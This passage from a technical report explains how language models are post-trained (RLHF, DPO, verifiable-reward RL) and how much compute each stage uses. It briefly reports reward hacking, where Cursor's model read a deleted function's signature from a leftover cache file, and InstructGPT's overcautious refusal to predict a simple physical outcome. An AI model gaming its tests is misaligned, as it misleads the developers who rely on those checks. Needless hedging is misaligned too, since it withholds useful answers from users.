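r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gives it. The first term is the reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. If training has made a response much more likely, the logarithm is large and more is subtracted from the reward. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. InstructGPT's full objective also has a term for predicting pretraining text, which limits the damage to other abilities.

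The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the supervised model gave the two garlic answers, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, equal probability, the model that maximizes this objective makes the better answer exp(0.8/β) times as likely as the other. That is about 5 times as likely when β is 0.5, and about 3,000 times when β is 0.1.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model from settling on a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters because a reward model only approximates people's judgment. It may give high scores to text that nobody would like if that text is very different from its training data, and training a model to maximise the score can lead it to produce such text.

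The penalty can't correct a preference that the raters really had. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this excessive caution comes partly from their instructions, which told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model would then have learned this preference from the contractors' ratings.

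### How people rated InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare each model's outputs on prompts from new customers with those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. From worst to best, the models ranked as plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt, the supervised model, and the preference-trained model, InstructGPT, which beat the supervised model in 73.4% of comparisons, plus or minus 2 points.

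In direct comparisons between models of the same size, people preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the example prompt 71 ± 4% of the time (the ranges are 95% confidence intervals). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

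A good prompt roughly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, from 15% to 29%. Two researchers each spent only an hour looking for their two best prompts, and the team kept the one with the highest reward model score. A longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

The design favours InstructGPT in two other ways. First, the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, so they were written as instructions, which suit InstructGPT better than GPT-3. The results changed little when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Second, the judges were the contractors who had supplied the training data. A separate group that had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

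The test can't establish whether the customers would have agreed. The contractors saw only the prompt and had to guess its purpose, and usually only one judged each comparison. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, which includes the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions.

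### Direct preference optimisation

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this sequence of fine-tuning, preference data, reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard one. The process is cumbersome because PPO keeps four networks in use at once: the model in training, the supervised model for comparison, the reward model and the network that estimates rewards. The model must also write new responses throughout training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a badly trained reward model can greatly affect the result.

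Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the same objective, in which a reference model π_ref, normally the supervised model, takes the place of π_SFT. One can write down the model that maximises this objective exactly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x), because the number of possible responses is astronomical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

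r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss, with the model in training, π, in place of π*, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

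At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred garlic answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.5, the expression in brackets becomes 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

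DPO therefore needs two networks instead of four, and the model doesn't need to generate text during training. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning. The more wrongly the model ranks a pair, the more that pair influences training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, and PPO beat them 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

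Most later comparisons have found the opposite. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic, industry and open-source studies consistently find that training with a reward model and fresh responses works better than learning from fixed pairs. This is odd in theory, because the reward model contains only information that was already in the pairs, and the paper proves that under ideal conditions the two methods arrive at the same model.

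Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A reward model then has a simpler rule to learn from the same comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search among models that do well by that rule. They tested several other explanations, such as a better-controlled penalty for drift, and found more evidence against those. But their experiments were mainly on summarisation with Pythia, a family of small research models, so the explanation is less certain than the difference it is meant to explain.

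### Rewards from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with an automatic check of the model's response. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a separate checker for each kind of task. In mathematics, the checker compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In programming, it runs the model's code against test cases. For precise instructions, such as a limit on length, it tests whether the response meets every condition.

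The training algorithm builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need a separate network to estimate rewards. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the group's average reward serves as the estimate. Suppose three of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.375, so each right attempt counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375, and training shifts probability from the wrong attempts to the right ones. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing, so the Olmo team discards such groups. For the smaller Think model, the version that reasons at length before it answers, the team also removed problems that the model already solved in more than five of eight attempts.

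Unlike preference training, RLVR doesn't require anyone to compare responses, and its reward doesn't depend on taste. But it works only where a program can check for success. In mathematics the program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. Olmo 3's version also includes rewards that aren't verifiable. About a fifth of the prompts for the Think models were general chat, and another language model scored the responses to these between 0 and 1.

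The team also dropped the penalty for drift, as many recent projects do, and saw no harm from it. This makes sense for mathematics, because checking an answer against the correct one works equally well however far the model has moved from its starting point. A model can still fit its training rewards too closely. When the team trained on only one kind of task, the model earned higher training rewards than with a mixture, but it did no better on tests and got worse at other tasks.

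### What each stage added to Olmo 3

Olmo 3's preference stage uses DPO, mostly on pairs that do not come from human judgments. For each prompt, Ettinger and colleagues generally took the preferred response from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a far weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B. For Instruct, they added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. Their first set of judged pairs did not improve on older data, probably because nearly all the responses were good and the pairs contained too little contrast. They fixed this by including responses from weak models and always using the worst response as the rejected one.

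One of their experiments tests what comparison adds to imitation. They took a 7-billion-parameter Think model that had finished supervised fine-tuning, with an average score of 70.3, and fine-tuned it further on only the preferred responses, which came from a strong model. The average fell to 64.5. When they instead used DPO, pairing each of the same responses with a worse one from a weak model, the average rose to 72.9. The model could still learn from the difference between the two models' responses, even though imitating the strong model's responses no longer helped.

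Ettinger and colleagues published scores after every stage, and the table shows those for the 32-billion-parameter models. IFEval and IFBench test how well a model follows precise instructions, MATH and AIME 2025 consist of mathematics problems, and PopQA tests factual recall. The last column shows Olmo 3.1 Think, for which the team extended the reinforcement learning (RL) from 750 steps to 2,300.

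| Test | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, RL | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, RL | Think, longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
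| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

DPO did little to improve how well the models followed precise instructions on IFEval, and it seems to have made the Think model slightly worse. The size of that loss is uncertain, because it is given as 1.4 points instead of 3.3 in another table in the same paper, and IFEval scores typically vary by about 0.9 points between runs. Reinforcement learning then brought large gains for Think, especially on IFBench, where the longer run doubled the DPO score. Following precise instructions is the skill that the checkers reward most directly. The training prompts included types of condition from IFEval, so IFBench is better evidence because its test conditions were new to the model.

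In mathematics, the later stages helped more where the supervised stage had left more room for improvement. Think already scored 95.6 on MATH after the supervised stage, and the later stages added almost nothing. Instruct rose from 8.2 to 57.9 on AIME, and more than two thirds of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Instruct had started from the fine-tuned Think model, which scored 66.2, but its own supervised stage then trained it to answer briefly. Scores on these tests rise with response length, and reinforcement learning allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens. Some of the gain may therefore have come from working problems out at length again rather than learning new mathematics.

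Chat scores show the opposite pattern. DPO raised Instruct's AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by about 10. Think gained 9.5 points from DPO but had lost them all by the end of the longer run. Similarly, in an earlier, smaller experiment, training only on precise instructions had made the model better at following them but worse at chat. Mixing in chat prompts prevented that loss, and the 7-billion-parameter Think model gained slightly on chat during its final training, but the mixture evidently did not prevent losses in the larger models. AlpacaEval is an imperfect measure because language models used as judges tend to favour long answers. The Olmo team found this bias in its own preference data and limited the length difference within its chat pairs to 100 tokens to keep Instruct from becoming wordy.

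Factual recall also rose with DPO and fell with reinforcement learning in both sizes of both models. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model ended at 14.1, below its 16.5 after supervised fine-tuning. None of the checkers in the final stage was designed to reward this kind of recall.

Reinforcement learning brings the largest gains on checkable tasks, but the preference stage still seems to help. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without DPO and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave an average of 70.1 over ten tests. Adding only reinforcement learning raised it to 71.9, adding only DPO to 72.7, and adding both to 74.1. The differences are small, and each result comes from a single run. DPO helped most clearly on tests that reinforcement learning did not improve, such as chat. After DPO the model was also more likely to solve an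 AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more correct attempts to reward.

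## The compute used by instruction tuning and preference training

Instruction tuning and preference training have usually used a few percent as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes far less. Few developers publish the numbers, but OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022, the Chinese company DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, and the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3 in 2025. In all three cases, the share depends heavily on what is counted.

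### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues report that training the 175-billion-parameter supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training the final InstructGPT took 60. These are 0.13% and 1.6% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3.

The 6ND rule turns the smaller figure into a number of tokens:

4.9 × (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

(4.2 × 10²⁰) / (6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4 × 10⁸ tokens

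This agrees well with the size of the training set, which had 12,725 examples that the model went through 16 times. If every example filled GPT-3's whole window of 2,048 tokens, the total would be 4.2 × 10⁸ tokens. The real examples were much shorter, averaging about 408 tokens for the prompt and 43 for the response, so the run contained only about 92 million tokens of text. The rest was probably padding, the filler that brings short examples up to a fixed length, unless OpenAI calculated the 4.9 figure from the full window. The responses total about 550,000 tokens, roughly the length of four novels.

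Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to processing pretraining text. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in eight pretraining examples for each of the 256,000 responses the model generated, to protect its other abilities. If those examples also filled the context window, they amount to 4.2 billion tokens, which by the same rule took about 51 petaflop/s-days. That leaves about 9 for generating the responses, scoring them and learning from the scores. On this estimate, learning from preferences used about 0.25% as much compute as pretraining did, and the mixed-in examples used 1.4%.

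Training the much smaller reward model added almost no compute. Even if every prompt had nine full-length responses, its single pass over the rankings would take about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day.

### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an even smaller share for post-training. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so it takes little compute to train for its size. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and extending the model to long documents took another 119,000. Post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.19% of pretraining. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost $10,000 and pretraining cost $5.3 million.

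Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, 5,000 GPU-hours would be enough to train on about 28 billion tokens, or fewer if part of that time went to generating the model's own responses.

The $10,000 doesn't include the cost of training another model, one of DeepSeek's R1 series, which wrote the examples from which DeepSeek-V3 learned much of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero, the first version, took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and that training R1 itself took another 80 hours on the same number. With 5,000 GPU-hours for preparing fine-tuning data, the total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, nearly 30 times V3's entire post-training and 5.5% of its pretraining. Not all of this should be added to V3's cost, because the model that wrote the examples may have been an earlier one with a different cost, and DeepSeek also used the R1 models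 for other things. But a developer without such a model could not have post-trained V3 in the same way for $10,000.

### Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues report how many GPUs they used for Olmo 3 and for how long, so the GPU-hours can be calculated. The first pretraining stage of the 32-billion-parameter model was scheduled to take about 977,000 GPU-hours. One supervised fine-tuning run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or 9,216 GPU-hours, which is 0.9% of the pretraining figure. But the team ran four of these at once, each with a different learning rate, because nobody can tell in advance which rate will work best. Together they took 36,864 GPU-hours, or 3.8% of the pretraining figure.

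Reinforcement learning used much more compute. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. This extension alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours, equal to 11.6% of the total for the first pretraining stage.

| Training | Compute | Pretraining | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 0.13% |
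| InstructGPT, preference-trained model | 60 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 0.19% |
| Olmo 3 32B, one supervised run | 9,216 GPU-hours | 977,000 GPU-hours | 0.9% |
| Olmo 3 32B, four supervised runs | 36,864 GPU-hours | 977,000 GPU-hours | 3.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, extra reinforcement learning | 113,000 GPU-hours | 977,000 GPU-hours | 11.6% |

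Measurements of the same project roughly confirm these figures. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 1,050,287 GPU-hours for pretraining, about 7% more than the schedule implies, and 9,015 and 9,055 for two supervised runs that the team merged into one model. They report 95,900 for Think's reinforcement learning, which equals about 18 days on 224 GPUs. The difference from 21 days may be lost time, or the two papers may have counted slightly different runs. These measurements rest on recorded GPU use, but they aren't an outside check because Morrison and Smith both worked on Olmo 3.

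Their figures also show how little compute ordinary instruction tuning can take. The supervised stage of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model took 647 GPU-hours, which is 0.06% of pretraining and costs about $1,300 at $2 an hour. Preference training and reinforcement learning brought Instruct's own total to 7,128 GPU-hours, or 0.7%. Instruct started from the model already fine-tuned on reasoning, so the 18,070 GPU-hours spent on that should arguably be included too, which raises the share to 2.4%.

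Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, estimates that until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The ratio was about 60 for InstructGPT, more than 500 for DeepSeek-V3 and 106 for a single supervised run of Olmo 3, so 100 is a reasonable rule of thumb for that period. According to Epoch AI, developers then found ways to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, and in some models the amount is now comparable to that used for pretraining.

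### Why the share is small

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same model as pretraining, and each token costs about the same to process. If a developer makes E passes over a fine-tuning set of D_ft tokens, after pretraining on D_pre tokens, the share is

(6 × N × E × D_ft) / (6 × N × D_pre) = E × D_ft / D_pre

The model's size, N, cancels out. A model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute to both pretrain and fine-tune, so the share stays the same.

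The compute used in fine-tuning depends on the number of training tokens and the number of passes over them. InstructGPT's supervised examples, padded to full length, came to 26 million tokens. Sixteen passes bring the total to about 416 million, or 0.14% of the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain GPT-3. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set for reasoning had about 22 billion tokens, more than 800 times as many. Two passes, as in the 7-billion-parameter model's run, make 44 billion, or 0.8% of the 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, which is close to the 0.9% share of GPU-hours. Pretraining sets have grown too, and InstructGPT's supervised run would be about 0.003% of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens.

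Developers could have used more tokens, but in the early experiments this soon stopped helping. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN collection, the score it received from the reward model levelled off after about 400,000 examples, and they judged that longer training was unlikely to improve people's ratings. The reward model overfitted quickly when they trained it for more than one pass over its data.

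The simple formula fails for reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning trained on about 18.7 billion tokens, only 0.34% of the pretraining tokens, yet took 9.1% of the GPU-hours. Most of the difference comes from generating the model's attempts, which it produces one token at a time. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it. The team used 68,500 of the 95,900 GPU-hours on chips that only generated attempts. The other 27,400 went to the chips that trained the model, which were idle about three quarters of the time because they were waiting for new attempts.

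The length of the attempts explains much of the gap in compute between the two kinds of assistant. Instruct, which gives shorter answers, trained on about 564 million tokens during reinforcement learning, a thirty-third of Think's total. Excluding the supervised training they share, Think's post-training used 17 times as much energy as Instruct's.

### What the compute figures leave out

The shares given so far exclude most of what a developer has to pay for. They cover only the training runs that led to a finished model and, in one case, runs at two extra learning rates.

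The most obvious omission from these compute figures is people's work. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked outputs for more than 33,000 prompts. Training that uses little compute can still require a lot of labor. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, discuss a project in which people judged 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. By their rough estimate, training a model on these judgments took 0.001% of the compute used in pretraining. Even at five seconds per step, the judging would have taken about 1,100 hours.

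Failed and exploratory runs are a larger item than the final runs themselves. Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates for their largest supervised model, which would have cost about 25 petaflop/s-days if each run went to the end. They still describe the whole project, including experiments and data collection, as costing a fraction of GPT-3's training. For Olmo 3 the experiments were a much bigger part of the work. Morrison and colleagues counted the GPU-hours of every stage for both model sizes, with and without development:

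| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | All runs (GPU-hours) | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 68.5% |
| Midtraining, long documents and tests of data mixtures | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 299,635 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 1,947 | 67,269 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 91.8% |

Post-training accounts for 9% of the GPU-hours in the final runs and 21% of the GPU-hours in all runs. A supervised run uses so little compute that a team can do dozens of them. It needs that many because, according to Ettinger and colleagues, the theory of post-training is too undeveloped to predict good settings. For every GPU-hour in the final preference training runs, the team used more than 33 on other attempts. A lab that already knew the right recipe could avoid most of this, so the final runs are a better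 estimate of the compute needed to copy a method, while the total for all runs is a better estimate of the compute needed to invent one.

After the 36 hours of supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo team spent about 12 more hours testing, merging and checking the results. Tests of reasoning models are slow because the models write long answers. Going from the start of pretraining to the evaluated Think model took 56 days, and post-training took up about nine of them, or 16%.

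The Olmo team also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips, to produce and filter examples for post-training. Those hours aren't directly comparable with hours on Nvidia's H100, because the AMD units are slower and draw about a third of the power. Morrison and colleagues converted energy to carbon dioxide at the same rate throughout, so emissions are a better comparison. Generating the data emitted an estimated 675 tonnes, while all the final training runs together, including the pretraining of both models, emitted 647. Preparing data for post-training therefore used about as much energy as training the finished models from beginning to end. This doesn't include the energy used to train the outside models, such as Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, whose answers went into the data.

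Commercial developers seem to divide their spending similarly. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The figure for Olmo 3 is 17.8% of GPU-hours, excluding data generation. The company estimates have wide error margins, and they measure money instead of arithmetic. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long, well-prepared run, so the final runs' share of the arithmetic would be higher. Denain and Wu also don't separate pretraining from post-training, so their figures don't show whether commercial labs devote as large a share of their experiments to post-training as the Olmo team did.

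### How much pretraining would give the same improvement

Ouyang and colleagues argue that preference training made their model more helpful to users than making it 100 times larger would have. Davidson and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general measure, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score, and some further technique raises that score. Let C′ be the pretraining compute that would reach the higher score without the technique. Then

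compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique did as much for that score as five times the pretraining would have done.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning improved InstructGPT's instruction following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. They base this on people's ratings of models of different sizes. Supervised fine-tuning improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and preference training improved on supervised fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase would have. All the GPT-3 models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so compute grows in proportion to size, and 30 × 130 = 3,900. They estimate that the fine-tuning used about 0.31% as much compute as pretraining. This is well below OpenAI's figures because it leaves out the pretraining text that Ouyang and colleagues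 mixed in.

The figure of 3,900 is a weak measurement. The largest GPT-3 model in the comparison is only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so no pair of models could directly show a larger gain. The estimate multiplies two gains, 130 and 30, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined techniques usually give less than the product. A footnote to the estimate multiplies 130 by 4 instead of 30, which gives 520. Davidson and colleagues also call the measure overly optimistic, because it relies on people's preference for the output, which the reinforcement learning was designed to maximise.

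On other tests the gain varies widely. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two summarisation tests and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so the gain there is more than 130. On many standard language tests there was no gain. Orca, a later model based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama, was trained on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using about 2.5% of its pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 across a range of tests. Their estimate again leaves out the teacher models' compute, and it relies on a comparison with ChatGPT, whose training compute they had to guess.

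A very high gain can also mean that extra pretraining does little for the score, which is likely for instruction following. A larger GPT-3 is better at predicting what comes after a request on a web page, but if the most likely continuation is another request, better prediction will not produce an answer. Dividing by the small benefit of extra pretraining then gives a huge gain, even if fine-tuning taught the model only to answer.

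## Cases in which post-training is not a small addition

Post-training takes far more than a few percent of the compute for some recent models that reason at length or work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. Their developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and at least one reports using more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model. Separately, developers now mix instructions and answers into the midtraining of base models, so some instruction tuning happens before post-training starts.

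### Reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining

DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to post-train V3, 0.19% as many as it used to pretrain it. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If pretraining cost about the same as V3's, that is at least 266,000 GPU-hours.

DeepSeek trained specialist models from the same base in six areas, including mathematics, programming and searching as an agent, using large-scale reinforcement learning for each. The specialists then wrote training examples for the final model. Training on these examples alone brought it almost to the specialists' level, and it then went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers believe that too little post-training is one reason open models lag behind commercial ones on hard tasks.

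Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training the model took more compute than pretraining its base model. It said it had scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. Cursor did not name the base model or give the amounts of compute.

More is known about the next version, Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies its base as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. Cursor continued pretraining it on a mixture of mostly code, ended that phase with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning. Digital Applied (2026), a trade blog, quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as writing that only about a quarter of the final model's compute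 came from the base. Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base in May 2026, and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of its compute went to Cursor's own training. If both figures count the base in the same way, Cursor's training rose from about 3 times the base model's compute to about 5.7 times. Both figures include the continued pretraining, so reinforcement learning alone accounts for a smaller share.

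OpenAI doesn't publish such figures, but Epoch AI thinks the same shift explains why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It roughly estimates that a model trained to reason can reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. A developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could then match the result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could presumably have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment, but larger models are slower and more expensive to experiment on, good training tasks were scarce, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. This compute comparison covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

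Developers could expand post-training quickly because it started so small. Tripling it adds about 2% to total compute when it uses 1% as much as pretraining, but makes the total 2.7 times as large when it already accounts for 85%, as Cursor's own training does for Composer 2.5. Epoch AI used this reasoning in September 2025 to argue that post-training could not keep growing at its current rate, which one estimate put at tenfold every four months, for much more than another year.

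This growth is in reinforcement learning, not in instruction tuning. Composer 2 had a short supervised fine-tuning phase, and one supervised fine-tuning run for Olmo 3 used under 1% of the GPU-hours of pretraining.

The size of the growth also depends on the unit. Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning took 9.1% as many GPU-hours as pretraining but only about 0.45% as much arithmetic. The arithmetic figure assumes 2N operations to generate each token and 6N to learn from it, where N is the number of parameters, and excludes attempts that the team discarded. The two measures differ by a factor of about 20, and DeepSeek and Cursor don't specify in their statements which one they use.

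### How little each attempt teaches

Reinforcement learning takes so much compute partly because each attempt is long and gives the model very little information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares it with pretraining in bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. A token to which the model gave a probability of one in eight carries three bits, and Ord takes three as typical for most of pretraining. An attempt that a checker marks only as right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long it is. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

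H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, each attempt gives the model on average at most 1 bit of information when it succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99 times in 100. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that a hard task for an agent could take a million tokens, which would make it about three million times less.

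These ratios are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and they don't measure how useful that information is. Ord points out that the result of a task always matters for that task, while much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has little value. Reinforcement learning has clearly worked in mathematics and programming despite its low information rate. Ord guesses that it works by teaching narrow skills in depth, and that models will gain fewer unexpected abilities in areas they weren't trained on.

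Rewards are also rare at the start. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) study a simplified mathematical model in which an attempt consists of T decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are right. If each is right with probability P, the chance of a reward is P to the power T. With six decisions, a learner that gets each decision right 60% of the time earns a reward in 4.7% of its attempts, and one that gets each right 90% of the time earns a reward in 53%. Learning therefore starts slowly and then speeds up. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand shortens the slow phase, and the researchers saw the same effect when they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on school mathematics problems.

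Later in training, the model needs harder problems. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the team had to keep selecting and creating harder ones, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it, with the program's tests used to check the result. Such tasks left room for cheating, and in one case the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

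Cursor also tried to get more training signal from each attempt, since attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the task, the final reward hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor's training program inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's resulting probabilities for the next tokens. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to move towards those probabilities without the hint.

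More detailed feedback can take up compute that would otherwise go to updating the model. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go*, divided a fixed compute budget between generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. For a 3-billion-parameter model with simple right-or-wrong rewards, training reward was highest when about 72% of the compute went to updates. When a second model scored the reasoning, training reward was highest with about 44% going to updates. The best accuracy on two mathematics tests was 71.4% with the scoring model and 70.8% without it. The tests had only 500 problems in all, so this difference could easily be chance.

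### Dividing a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to decide when to stop pretraining and start reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with small language models that play chess, because a program can check every move and because trying many combinations of the two stages on ordinary text would have taken too much compute.

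Shen and colleagues followed the usual order of training. Their models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict moves in human chess games from Lichess, with four tokens per move. Supervised fine-tuning then taught them to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. In reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. To compare ways of dividing the budget, the researchers took models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), stopped pretraining at 8 to 11 points for each size, and ran reinforcement learning from there, for a total of 36 combinations.

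With a small budget, it was best to spend nearly everything on pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Shen and colleagues summarise the runs in a formula for R, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

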